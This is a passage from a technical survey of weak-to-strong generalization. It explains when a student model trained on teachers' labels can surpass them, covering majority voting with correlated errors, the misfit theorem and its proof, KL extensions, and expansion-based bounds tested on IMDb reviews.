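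The balance between teachers also affected the result. A plain version of the method, which chose questions at random and gave longer answers more weight, recovered only 30% of the specialists' gain, compared with 97% for the full method. On business tasks that required using tools, the plain version did worse than the starting model.

Lu, Chen and Tang (2026), in *Beyond the Best Teacher*, deliberately created teachers with different strengths. They trained four in turn from the same small model, giving each new teacher only the problems that no earlier teacher solved more than half the time. The student beat the best teacher in all three areas they tested:

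| Task | Best single teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.37 | 16.70 |
| Programming | 19.23 | 20.83 |
| Following instructions | 26.67 | 28.50 |

The gain in mathematics is small, though a larger version of the model improved more, from 20.55 to 21.97. The teachers' different strengths were not enough by themselves to produce a gain. When the four teachers had equal weight on every problem, the student scored 15.81 in mathematics, below the best teacher and close to the teachers' average of 15.91. The full method weighted each teacher on each problem using a program that checked answers, so the student received information that the teachers' answers did not contain.

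### Answers that no teacher had

Selection requires at least one teacher that can answer the question correctly. Cunningham's account of interpolation covers questions that no teacher can answer alone. Suppose every answer has the form *a* ± *b* ± *c*, where the question determines the signs and the unknown values are *a* = 10, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2. One teacher has seen that *a* + *b* + *c* = 15 and *a* − *b* + *c* = 9. A second has seen that *a* + *b* + *c* = 15 and *a* + *b* − *c* = 11. Neither has seen *a* − *b* − *c*, which is 5.

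The first teacher's observations determine that *b* = 3 and *a* + *c* = 12, but not the separate values of *a* and *c*. In Cunningham's model, teachers split such a sum evenly, so this one answers 6 − 3 − 6 = −3. The second teacher's observations determine that *c* = 2 and *a* + *b* = 13, so it answers −2. A student trained on all the observations has three equations for three unknowns and gets 9 + 11 − 15 = 5. On this question, the student is more accurate than either teacher and than the average of their answers, −2.5.

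The student succeeds here because it assumes the right form for the answers and because the teachers recorded only what they had seen. If both teachers also recorded guesses for every other question, the student would learn the average of their answers. On the question whose answer is 9, the second teacher would guess 2, so the student would answer 5.5 and do worse than the first teacher, which had seen the correct answer.

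Abreu and colleagues tested a related ability, skill generalization, with questions that join two facts. For example, one teacher might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, and the question asks which award the film's writer won. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the single facts, plus 80,000 joined facts that lay within a single teacher's expertise. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed facts from two teachers, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%.

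Letting the model name the writer before naming the award raised its accuracy to over 60%. Each step then requires only a fact that some teacher knew, so the problem becomes selecting the right facts.

Their explanation is that a learner prefers the simpler of two ways to fit its training data. It can memorise the joined facts, which takes one entry for each, or store the single facts and combine them, which takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed amount of complexity for the combining step. With 80,000 joined facts and 54,500 single ones, combining was already simpler unless that added complexity was large. The model still failed on most questions when it had to answer directly, so a preference for simplicity at best partly predicts what a network learns.

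### When teachers share errors

A vote cannot correct an error that most teachers make. Suppose 20% of yes-or-no questions contain a trap. Each teacher is right on 85% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the traps, which gives 70% accuracy as before. The teachers err independently within each type of question. The majority of three is now right on 75.7% of questions, down from 78.4%. Adding more teachers cannot raise this above 80%, because the majority of a large group gets almost every trap wrong.

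*Odds Law* (2026) proves that the limit on repeated samples from one teacher also applies to several teachers. With enough teachers, the majority is wrong only on questions where a teacher is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the majority converges on the truth however correlated the errors are, although correlation slows the convergence. The formula for effective votes in *Model Capability Dominates* therefore describes how sharply a vote settles on an answer, but not whether that answer is right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model to the votes of 28 language models. That model has a similar limit, because some error remains even in larger committees.

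Language models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A student trained on equal numbers of labels from all 15 would learn the shared mistakes as the most probable answers.

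Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three from a pool of 30 language models. On a test of academic knowledge, majority voting beat the group's best member in only 10% of the groups, even though the other members always answered some questions correctly that the best one missed. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same pattern when models judged other models' answers, with the best jury of three scoring 0.06 points above the best single judge.

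A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best teacher because the other teachers are much weaker. If three teachers have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% and err independently, their majority is right on 79.2% of questions. That is better than their 70% average, but anyone who knew which teacher was best would do better to train the student on that teacher alone.

### Measuring the overlap

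The labels alone cannot reveal an error that all the teachers share. If three teachers estimate a quantity as 7, 9 and 11, their disagreements look the same whether the truth is 9 or 15. Li and Cai prove that this missing information can reverse which teacher should get more weight, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Some methods, of which the Dawid–Skene model from 1979 is the best known, do estimate teachers' accuracy from their agreement. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that these methods assume teachers err independently once the true answer is fixed, and that language models with common training data do not.

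With ground truth for a few hundred questions, one can count how often each pair of teachers is wrong together. Kim uses an identity that links this count to their disagreement, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two is right:

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × disagreement

Two independent teachers with 70% accuracy are both wrong on 9% of questions and disagree on 42%. If two teachers with the same accuracy are both wrong on 20%, they disagree on only 20%, and their errors overlap far more than chance would produce. Disagreement alone is a poor guide to choosing teachers because weaker teachers make more errors and so have more chances to disagree. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim found that groups with more shared errors gained less from voting, though the relationship was modest.

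How often pairs of teachers are both wrong does not determine how accurate their majority vote will be. In the earlier table, the group whose pairs were both wrong on 15% of questions had a less accurate majority than the group whose pairs were both wrong on 30%. These counts also omit whether the two teachers gave the same wrong answer. A more direct check is to pool the teachers' answers to the test questions in the proportions planned for the training data, and score the most common answer to each question. If that score is below the best teacher's, voting gives no reason to expect the student to surpass that teacher. The best teacher should be chosen on separate questions, because using the same ones for choosing and scoring favours whichever teacher was lucky. When Kim separated the two steps, the share of groups in which the vote beat the chosen teacher rose from 10% to 19%.

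The proportions need care when several teachers are versions of the same model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that a family of models with nearly identical errors supplies about one independent vote but gets a vote for every member, and proposes voting within each family first. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, errors were no more alike within families than between them, though they were so correlated across models that 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. The pooled answers are therefore worth scoring twice, once with equal weight for each teacher and once with equal weight for each family.

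## When the student cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes

Averaging cannot remove a consistent error in the labels, but a student can still avoid an error that it cannot express. Suppose a teacher marks essays on their content but adds a point for neat handwriting. A student that sees only typed transcripts cannot learn this habit, because it has to give the same mark to any two essays with the same text.

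Suppose two essays both deserve a 2, but the teacher gives the neat one a 3 and the untidy one a 2. A student that can't tell them apart and minimises squared error will give both 2.5. The teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while the student's is 0.25, even though the teacher would give the same marks every time.

Charikar and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Their student is a pretrained model that converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Training keeps the representation fixed and fits only a simple function, usually a linear one, on top of it. The functions that training could produce form the student's hypothesis class, and training selects the one closest to the teacher's labels. Mathematicians call this a projection because it resembles dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane.

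### The misfit theorem

Write *y* for the truth, *t* for the teacher's answer and *s* for the student's, and let E be the average over all inputs. The teacher's error is E[(*t* − *y*)²], the student's error is E[(*s* − *y*)²], and the misfit is E[(*t* − *s*)²]. The theorem states that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

It has three conditions, none of which restricts the teacher. The hypothesis class must contain the truth. It must also be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Finally, the student must be the function in the class with the smallest misfit over all inputs, not only those it trained on.

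The proof begins by splitting the teacher's error at the student's answer:

E[(*t* − *y*)²] = E[(*t* − *s*)²] + E[(*s* − *y*)²] + 2E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *y*)]

The first term on the right is the misfit and the second is the student's error, so the theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To see why it isn't, move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, so that it answers *s* + λ(*y* − *s*). Convexity ensures that this new function is also in the class. Its misfit is

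E[(*t* − *s*)²] + 2λE[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *y*)] + λ²E[(*s* − *y*)²]

which cannot be smaller than the student's, because the student already had the smallest misfit in the class. When λ is tiny, the λ² term is negligible next to the λ term. The λ term therefore cannot be negative, which completes the proof.

Geometrically, the teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the class consists of all linear functions of the representation, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit by Pythagoras's theorem. In the essay example, both are (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25.

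If the set of functions the student can represent is not convex, the student can do worse than the teacher even when that set contains the true function. Suppose the right answer is 0, the teacher answers 2, and the student can answer only 0 or 3. The student picks 3 because 3 is closer than 0 to the teacher's answer, so its squared error is 9, while the teacher's is 4.

### When the truth lies outside the class

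Suppose instead that the essays come from an examination in which handwriting counts, and the correct marks are 3 for the neat essay and 1 for the untidy one. The teacher's marks of 3 and 2 have the same error as before, 0.5, but the student's mark of 2.5 for both now has an error of (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. The student cannot give the two essays different marks, so the limit that removed the teacher's mistake in the earlier case now removes correct information.

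In every row of this table, the teacher's marks are 3 and 2, the student's are 2.5 and 2.5, and the misfit is 0.25:

| Correct marks | Teacher's error | Student's error | Lowest error possible for this student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For a student that can produce any linear function of its representation, Li and Cai give the exact gain:

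gain = the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent − the error the student would have if trained on ground truth

In the first two rows, the student removes 0.25 of the teacher's error. It adds no new error in the first row but adds 1 in the second, so its error there is 0.75 higher than the teacher's. In the third row, the teacher makes no errors, so all of the student's misfit is added error.

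The student's class therefore has to include the truth but exclude the teacher's mistakes. A larger class is more likely to include the truth, but it is also more likely to include the teacher's function. If it does, the student copies the teacher, the misfit is zero, and the theorem guarantees no gain. A large network that trains all its weights can fit almost any set of labels, so the theorem is of little use here. Burns and colleagues trained their students this way, so their gains need further explanation.

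Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for cases where the truth is slightly outside the class and the student has only *n* labels. Let ε be the lowest error that any function in the class can achieve. The student's error can exceed the earlier limit by the sum of two terms, one proportional to √ε and the other to 1/*n*^¼. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels. The guarantee is useful only when the misfit is larger than this sum. For the handwriting examination, where ε is 1, the inequality in their proof limits the student's error only to about 4.7, even with unlimited labels.

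Regularisation can break the third condition, because it stops the student from getting as close to the labels as its class allows. Li and Cai give the example of a student that outputs half of whatever value it is trained on. If the truth is 1 and the teacher outputs 1, the student outputs 0.5 and does worse than the teacher, although its class contains the truth. If the teacher outputs 2 instead, the student is right.

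### How closely the gain follows the misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial problems in which the correct answer was a linear function of 16 features computed by a random neural network. They pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student on other problems of the same kind. For each of 100 new problems, they fitted the teacher's last layer to 2,000 correct answers, then fitted the student's last layer to the teacher's answers on 2,000 fresh inputs. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, even though the student used learned features rather than the true ones.

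Swapping the two networks made the student lose accuracy by an amount roughly equal to the misfit. The student had a similar loss without a swap when pretraining covered only 5 problems with 250 examples each, instead of 10 problems with 2,000 each. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one. The same misfit can therefore accompany a gain or a loss in accuracy, and the sizes of the two networks do not determine which.

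The researchers then predicted chemical properties such as solubility, using a 12-layer student and eight small two-layer teachers on each of three datasets. The gain rose with the misfit, but the average gain was smaller than the misfit in all 24 combinations. On the ESOL dataset, four teachers had a misfit larger than their error. This cannot happen when the theorem's conditions hold, because the student's error would have to be negative.

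Even so, the quantity was a fairly good guide for choosing a teacher. The proposed rule is to train one student on each teacher's labels and keep the student with the smallest difference between the teacher's error and the misfit. This rule selected the best of the eight students on two datasets, Lipop and ESOL. On the third, FreeSolv, it selected the fourth best, which had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student and 10.45 for the worst.

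To apply the rule, someone must know the teacher's error, which requires ground truth. Anyone with enough ground truth to measure that error could usually score the students directly, so the rule mainly helps when the teachers have already been measured. Choosing the teacher with the largest misfit would often be a mistake, even though it needs no ground truth. Under the theorem's conditions, a teacher with an error of 10 and a misfit of 8 leaves the student with an error of up to 2, while a teacher with an error of 1 and a misfit of 0.5 leaves it with at most 0.5.

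Charikar and colleagues saw much the same pattern when models scored school essays and French reviews of public services. The pattern also held in artificial problems after they added a nonlinear step that made the student's class non-convex. Convexity may therefore matter less in practice than the counterexample with 0 and 3 suggests, though they tried only three such steps.

### Extending the theorem to classification

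Squared error suits numerical answers, but classifiers output probabilities and usually train on cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. To construct one, take a convex function and draw its tangent at a point *q*. The divergence of *p* from *q* is the height of the function above that tangent at *p*. Starting from the function *p*² gives the squared difference (*p* − *q*)². Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities is

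KL(*p*, *q*) = sum over answers of *p* log(*p*/*q*)

This equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on *p*. The same three conditions then give

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher)

The order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary training minimises KL(teacher, student), but the theorem requires the student to minimise KL(student, teacher). Suppose a student must give the same probability for two inputs to which the teacher assigns 99% and 50%. Ordinary training produces their average, 74.5%. The reversed loss averages the log-odds and produces 90.9%, so the teacher's confident answer counts for more.

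In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same inequality. They argue that the reversed loss suits weak teachers, whose confident predictions are more reliable than the small probabilities they assign to other answers. It should do harm when a teacher is confidently wrong. They found that reversed losses produced better students in most of their tests, but Xu and colleagues report more mixed results. On a dataset about recognising harmless answers, reverse cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy for five of six teacher–student pairs. On a harder dataset of human preferences, where accuracy was below 70%, it did better for all six, by up to 1.4 points. Reverse cross-entropy also held up much better when Xu and colleagues pushed the teacher's probabilities towards 50%.

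A lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the correct answer to each of three questions is yes, and the teacher gives yes probabilities of 51%, 51% and 1%. A student that must give the same probability for every question will give 18% if it trains on the reversed loss. Its average cross-entropy is 1.71, down from the teacher's 1.98, and the drop equals the misfit, consistent with the theorem. But the student favors no on every question and gets all three wrong, whereas the teacher got two right.

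Convexity is also harder to satisfy in classification. A classifier's last layer usually turns a linear score into a probability, and the average of two such layers is generally not another layer of the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of *k* last layers. This adds an error of at most the order of √(*c*/*k*) for *c* classes, provided that regularisation keeps the probabilities away from zero and one.

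The researchers tested this with 100 layers on four text datasets, using the smallest GPT-2 model as the teacher and three larger ones as students. Every student had a lower loss than the teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. Their gain over the teacher was consistently smaller than the misfit. One reason is that the students made substantial errors even when they trained on ground truth, so the truth lay outside their class. When the researchers scored everything against the predictions of the best student trained on ground truth, which do lie in the class, the gain matched the misfit more closely.

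### Dropping convexity

By averaging over the randomness in training both models, Xu and colleagues remove the requirements that the class be convex and contain the truth. For squared error,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2 × √(student's error) × √(distance to the average teacher)

where the distance is the mean squared difference between the student's answers and the average answers of all the teachers that could have led to that student. If the distance is zero, the student gains the whole misfit.

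They describe a case in which this happens. The teacher is a linear function whose weights vary randomly between training runs, and the student has fewer labels than the teacher has weights. As the student grows, the last term disappears and the misfit approaches *B*(1 − γ), where *B* is the variance of the teacher's weights and γ is the number of labels per weight. With half as many labels as weights, the gain is *B*/2. This case is favourable because the average teacher's answers shrink towards zero as the number of weights grows, so the labels are almost entirely noise.

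Too few labels can have the same effect as a narrow model class. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes this for a linear student that fits its *m* labels with the smallest possible weights. The student's solution lies in a space of only *m* dimensions, which may not contain the teacher's function.

The result is much weaker for one finished teacher. If the teacher does not vary, the average teacher is simply that teacher, and the distance equals the misfit. The inequality then reduces to

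√(teacher's error) ≥ |√(student's error) − √(misfit)|

This is the triangle inequality, which holds for any two models and any truth. Someone with a single set of labels from a fixed teacher therefore still needs the truth to be in the student's class, or some other reason to expect a gain.

### What can be checked without ground truth

Measuring the misfit requires only the teacher's labels, and is best done on inputs the student has not trained on, because a student that memorises its training labels has no misfit on them. The triangle inequality then limits how far apart the two models' errors can be. If the teacher's error is 0.5 and the misfit is 0.25, the student's error must be between 0.04 and 1.46. With a misfit of 0.01, the range narrows to between 0.37 and 0.65. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves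 a similar limit for classification, where the difference in loss is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement. A student that imitates its teacher very closely therefore cannot gain much, and training pushes the student towards closer imitation.

The training method usually determines whether the class is convex. Training only a linear last layer with squared error gives a convex class, but training all the weights of a neural network does not.

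We cannot tell from the teacher's labels whether the truth is in the class. All three rows of the essay table have the same labels, student and misfit, but the student gains in only one. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, the same teachers' labels and the same error for a student trained on ground truth. A student trained on one teacher's labels lowers the error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Li and Cai prove that in one of the two situations, any method without ground truth will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student gains.

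The missing information is a single number, however. For any teacher and student,

gain = E[*t*²] − E[*s*²] − 2E[*y*(*t* − *s*)]

and only the last average involves the truth. For the essays, the first two terms are 6.5 and 6.25. The last average is 0 when both essays deserve a 2, which gives a gain of 0.25, and 0.5 when they deserve 3 and 1, which gives a loss of 0.75. A sample of inputs with known answers is enough to estimate it. The number of answers needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with one over the square of its size, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. It grows slowly with the number of teachers. In Li and Cai's simulations, settling the question for 256 unrelated cases at once took 749 known answers, against 175 for two.

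Researchers who have ground truth can also test the theorem's main condition by training the same student on correct labels. If the student still makes large errors on new inputs after training on plenty of these labels, the truth is probably outside its class, and the misfit is not a safe estimate of the gain.

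## When similar examples carry correct labels

A student that can copy its teacher's mistakes may still avoid them if copying would make it wrong on similar inputs that the teacher labelled correctly. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative, and mislabels 12 out of 100 negative ones. These 100 reviews form ten groups of ten paraphrases, and the student gives every review in a group the same answer. If two reviews in a group have the wrong label, repeating those mistakes would make the student disagree with the other eight labels, so training favours the correct answer.

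How much this helps depends on where the mistakes fall:

| Where the teacher's 12 mistakes fall | Labels the student disagrees with | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One or two in every group | 12 | 0 |
| All ten reviews in one group, plus one in each of two others | 2 | 10 |
| Six in each of two groups | 8 | 20 |

In effect, the student learns the majority label within each group of similar reviews. Where wrong labels outnumber correct ones, it also mislabels the reviews that the teacher got right.

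### Two students of the same rule

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on 50,000 film reviews from the website IMDb, half of them positive. Their teacher was the keyword rule described earlier, which goes by whichever of "incredible" and "horrible" occurs more often in a review. It labels only 6% of the reviews. They compared two students, both of them linear classifiers. One used word counts and the other used SentenceBERT's representation of the text. The figures for the SentenceBERT student are averages over five training runs:

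| Reviews | Teacher | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the teacher | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by the teacher | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, unlabelled | no answer | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, unlabelled | no answer | 0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The word-count student copied the rule exactly and classified every unlabelled review as negative. The SentenceBERT student came within 8 points of the 89.4% accuracy the same classifier reached when trained on ground truth. On the reviews the teacher had labelled, accuracy rose from about 82% to 87%, and nearly all of that gain came from negative reviews. The 2-point gain on positive reviews is smaller than the variation between training runs.

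Both students saw the same reviews, so the difference comes from which reviews each one treats as similar. Replacing "incredible" with "unbelievable" removes the only word in the text to which the word-count student gives positive weight. SentenceBERT turns the two versions into similar lists of numbers, and a linear classifier usually gives similar lists the same answer. Lang and colleagues call the texts that count as similar to a review its neighbourhood. A student is robust at a review if it gives the whole neighbourhood the same answer.

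### From co-training to expansion

The idea goes back to *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998), which aimed to classify university web pages from very few labelled examples. Each page comes with two kinds of evidence, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. A link containing "my advisor", for instance, probably leads to a faculty member's page. A rule based on links can therefore label many pages for a student that uses only the words on them, and the student can later label pages for a model that uses only links. Blum and Mitchell named this method co-training.

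Blum and Mitchell's main result assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent once the page's class is fixed. The faculty pages that the link rule mislabels then have the same mix of words as the faculty pages it labels correctly. A student given only the words cannot distinguish the two groups, so the teacher's systematic errors act like random label noise. They proved that a teacher whose answers are even slightly informative can then train a student to arbitrarily high accuracy, provided that the student's training method tolerates random noise.

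Let α be the share of a class that the teacher mislabels, and *D* the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher. In the form that Lang and colleagues give, the result is

student's error ≤ (*D* − α) ÷ (1 − 2α)

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of faculty pages and the student disagrees with it on 26%, the student is wrong on at most 10%. This bound is Angluin and Laird's formula for the rate of disagreement under random noise, rearranged to give the student's error.

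Independence is a strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell call it somewhat plausible, since different people write a page and the links to it, but they also point out that their own theorem is evidence against it. If it held, unlabelled pages alone would narrow the possible classifications to four, two of which put every page in the same class. In 2004, *Co-Training and Expansion*, by Balcan, Blum and Yang, proposed a much weaker assumption called expansion. Its analysis still required the teacher's confident labels to be correct, so it could not explain how a student corrects them.

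Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, which first appeared in 2020, extended the idea to neural networks and to teachers that make mistakes. They treat two images as neighbours if small alterations, of the kind that researchers use to enlarge training sets, can make them nearly identical. Expansion then means that any small set of images from one class has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large as the set. If *c* is above 3 and the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, then

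student's error ≤ [2/(*c* − 1)] × teacher's error + [2*c*/(*c* − 1)] × μ

where μ is the share of images with a neighbour from a different class. With *c* = 5, a teacher error of 20% and μ = 1%, the student's error is at most 10% + 2.5% = 12.5%. The theorem covers a student whose training penalises both disagreement with the teacher and different answers to neighbouring images. The right balance between the two penalties depends on *c*, so whoever trains the student has to know *c* in advance.

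The neighbours do not have to be in the training set. Wei and colleagues showed this with pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, because they could search everything it could produce. They found correctly classified images very close to typical misclassified ones, while the closest matches in a training set of 100,000 generated images were much further away. Looking up the nearest training image would therefore help little, but a network that responds smoothly to small changes in its input can benefit from neighbours that were not in its training data.

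### A bound on the student's error

Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to one true class at a time. Take the negative reviews that the teacher labelled, and let a review's neighbours be its paraphrases. Now pick any set of correctly labelled reviews on which some student in the hypothesis class would be right and robust, as long as the set is not too small. The reviews satisfy expansion with constant *c* if

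share of mislabelled reviews with a neighbour in the set > *c* × share of correctly labelled reviews in the set

If *c* is 0.8, for example, a set containing half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. In the ten groups of paraphrases, *c* is about 0.81 when every group contains one or two mistakes. It is zero in the other two cases, because most groups contain no mistakes and so have no mislabelled neighbours.

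The bound follows from the accounting identity for corrections and losses. The student's error is α, plus the share of reviews where only the teacher is right, minus the share the student corrects. Both kinds of review are disagreements, so together they cannot exceed *D*. This gives

student's error ≤ α + *D* − 2 × share corrected

Expansion guarantees a minimum number of corrections. Suppose the student is right and robust on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled reviews. Their neighbours then include at least ¾*c* of the mislabelled reviews, and the student gives those the same answer, which is the correct one. The share corrected is therefore at least ¾*c*α. Adding a term for the share *N* of reviews at which the student is not robust gives the theorem:

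student's error ≤ *D* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × *N*

Measuring the first term, *D*, requires only the teacher's labels. It counts every disagreement with them as a possible error. The second term is the teacher's error, reduced according to how well mistakes and correct labels are mixed. Without expansion, this term equals α, and the bound guarantees no improvement. The third term is a penalty for answering neighbours differently. A student that copies every label has *D* = 0, but if the reviews expand, it must often answer neighbours differently, so *N* is large.

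The theorem also requires α to be below one half. The share of reviews on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is not robust can be at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4, which secures the three quarters. Lang and colleagues allow any definition of neighbourhood. Counting more distant texts as neighbours raises *c* but makes it harder for the student to be robust.

They measured these quantities for the SentenceBERT student:

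| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher, *D* | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Teacher's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's worst error in five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The formula above gives a bound of 0.09 for negative reviews and 0.37 for positive ones. The table uses a tighter version, which calculates from *D* how often the student must be right on correctly labelled reviews. For negative reviews this is about 97% of the time, well above three quarters, so the bound drops to 0.05. For positive reviews it is almost exactly three quarters, so the bound stays at 0.37.

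The bound therefore predicted an improvement only for the class that had one. In the other class, the worst student did slightly worse than the teacher. But the numbers are not guarantees, because Lang and colleagues left out the term for non-robust reviews. If the student had answered even one paraphrase differently for about a quarter of the negative reviews, the full bound would have been no better than the teacher's error. The worst error of 0.04 is also slightly below the average of 0.045 implied by the accuracies they report elsewhere, but this difference is small compared with 0.11.

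Few students give every paraphrase of a text the same answer. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a second version that tolerates exceptions. If a student gives a random review and a random paraphrase of it different answers 1% of the time, then at most 10% of reviews can have more than 10% of their paraphrases answered differently. The second version counts only those reviews as non-robust, but it also requires that expansion not depend on a few rare paraphrases.

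The new theorem also covers cases that the older approach misses. Lang and colleagues restated the result of Wei and colleagues in their own terms. In that form, it requires the mislabelled reviews to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, as measured by a constant that must exceed α/(1 − α). The older result applies to the negative reviews, where they measured 0.17 against a threshold of 0.12, but not to the positive reviews, where they measured 0.32 against 0.49.

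### Inputs the teacher left unlabelled

The rule gives no label to 94% of the reviews, so most of the answers the student adds are for reviews the teacher left unlabelled. Neighbours also explain how the student can get these right. If a robust student is wrong about an unlabelled review, it is also wrong about that review's neighbours, some of which carry correct labels. It therefore disagrees with those labels during training, so a student that disagrees with few labels can have made only a few such mistakes.

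Some disagreement comes from being right, however. When the student correctly answers an unlabelled review that has mislabelled neighbours, it answers those correctly too, and so disagrees with their labels. Let *c*₁ be the expansion from unlabelled reviews to correctly labelled ones, and *c*₂ the expansion to mislabelled ones. For a robust student, the result is

error on unlabelled reviews ≤ (*D* − *c*₂α) ÷ [*c*₁ − (*c*₁ + *c*₂)α]

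As before, the full theorem adds a term for non-robust reviews. It also does not apply to sets of mistakes smaller than the minimum size in the definition of expansion. When both constants equal 1, the formula is the same as Blum and Mitchell's.

| Unlabelled reviews | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Bound on the student's error | Student's worst error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
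| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are informative because they are below 0.5, the error from guessing, though the bound for negative reviews is more than twice the actual error. Accounting for the mislabelled neighbours is essential, because a simpler bound that ignores them, *D* ÷ [*c*₁(1 − α)], is 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, both above 0.5.

People often discard the labels a teacher is least confident about. This lowers α, but it also leaves more inputs unlabelled. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that stricter filtering can make the remaining labelled inputs less like the unlabelled ones. Fewer unlabelled inputs then have labelled neighbours, so the guarantee for unlabelled inputs can be weaker even though the remaining labels are more accurate.

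### Estimating expansion from paraphrases

A sample of reviews rarely contains two that are paraphrases of each other, so counting neighbours within the sample would show no expansion even where there is plenty. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours. For each mislabelled review, a paraphrasing model first produced a version without either keyword. GPT-4 then rewrote one sentence to include the keyword that leads to the correct label. In their example, "incredible burden" becomes "burden" and then "horrible burden", which the teacher labels correctly. They used a classifier trained on ground truth to reject versions whose sentiment had changed.

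For a given student, the estimate of expansion is then roughly a ratio:

*c* ≈ (share of mislabelled reviews whose rewritten version the student gets right) ÷ (share of correctly labelled reviews the student gets right)

The theorem requires the smallest such ratio over all the students that training could produce. Checking every possible set of reviews is infeasible because even 100 reviews have more than 10³⁰ subsets. The general problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Lang and colleagues prove that if the check is restricted to sets that the student's hypothesis class can produce, the estimate becomes reliable as the sample grows, and simpler classes need smaller samples. They leave open whether the smallest ratio can be found efficiently.

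The expansion estimate is the lowest ratio among five students, each trained on a different random sample. This may overstate expansion, because another student could have had a lower ratio. Using only one rewritten version of each review can understate it, because a review may have other neighbours that would have counted. It is unclear which error is larger. The method also needs ground truth to separate mislabelled reviews from correctly labelled ones, so it can help explain why a student improved but cannot predict an improvement from the teacher's labels alone.

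Others have since used the formula on images. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), a study of cell nuclei in brain scans, defined neighbours by closeness in a model's features. The bound on the student's error was 0.32, and its actual error was 0.17, lower than the teacher's. The study describes the two numbers as reasonably close, but a bound of 0.32 can predict an improvement only over a teacher that is wrong more than 32% of the time.

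### Mistakes without correct neighbours

Similar examples cannot correct the teacher's mistakes when those mistakes fill a whole region, as with the cubic curves that GPT-4o mislabelled. The same problem occurs with numerical answers when a teacher averages over nearby inputs, because it will be wrong on both sides of any sudden jump in the true answer. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that local smoothing methods have a strong bias of this kind, and that a student trained to match a biased teacher learns its errors.

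Spurious correlations can also produce such regions. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a teacher may learn to rely on the background and mislabel most cows on sand. The result is a group of similar photographs with few correct labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this problem on four image datasets. They trained only the last layer of each model and varied the share of exceptions, such as cows on sand, in the student's training images. They did not measure expansion, but their results bear on the same question.

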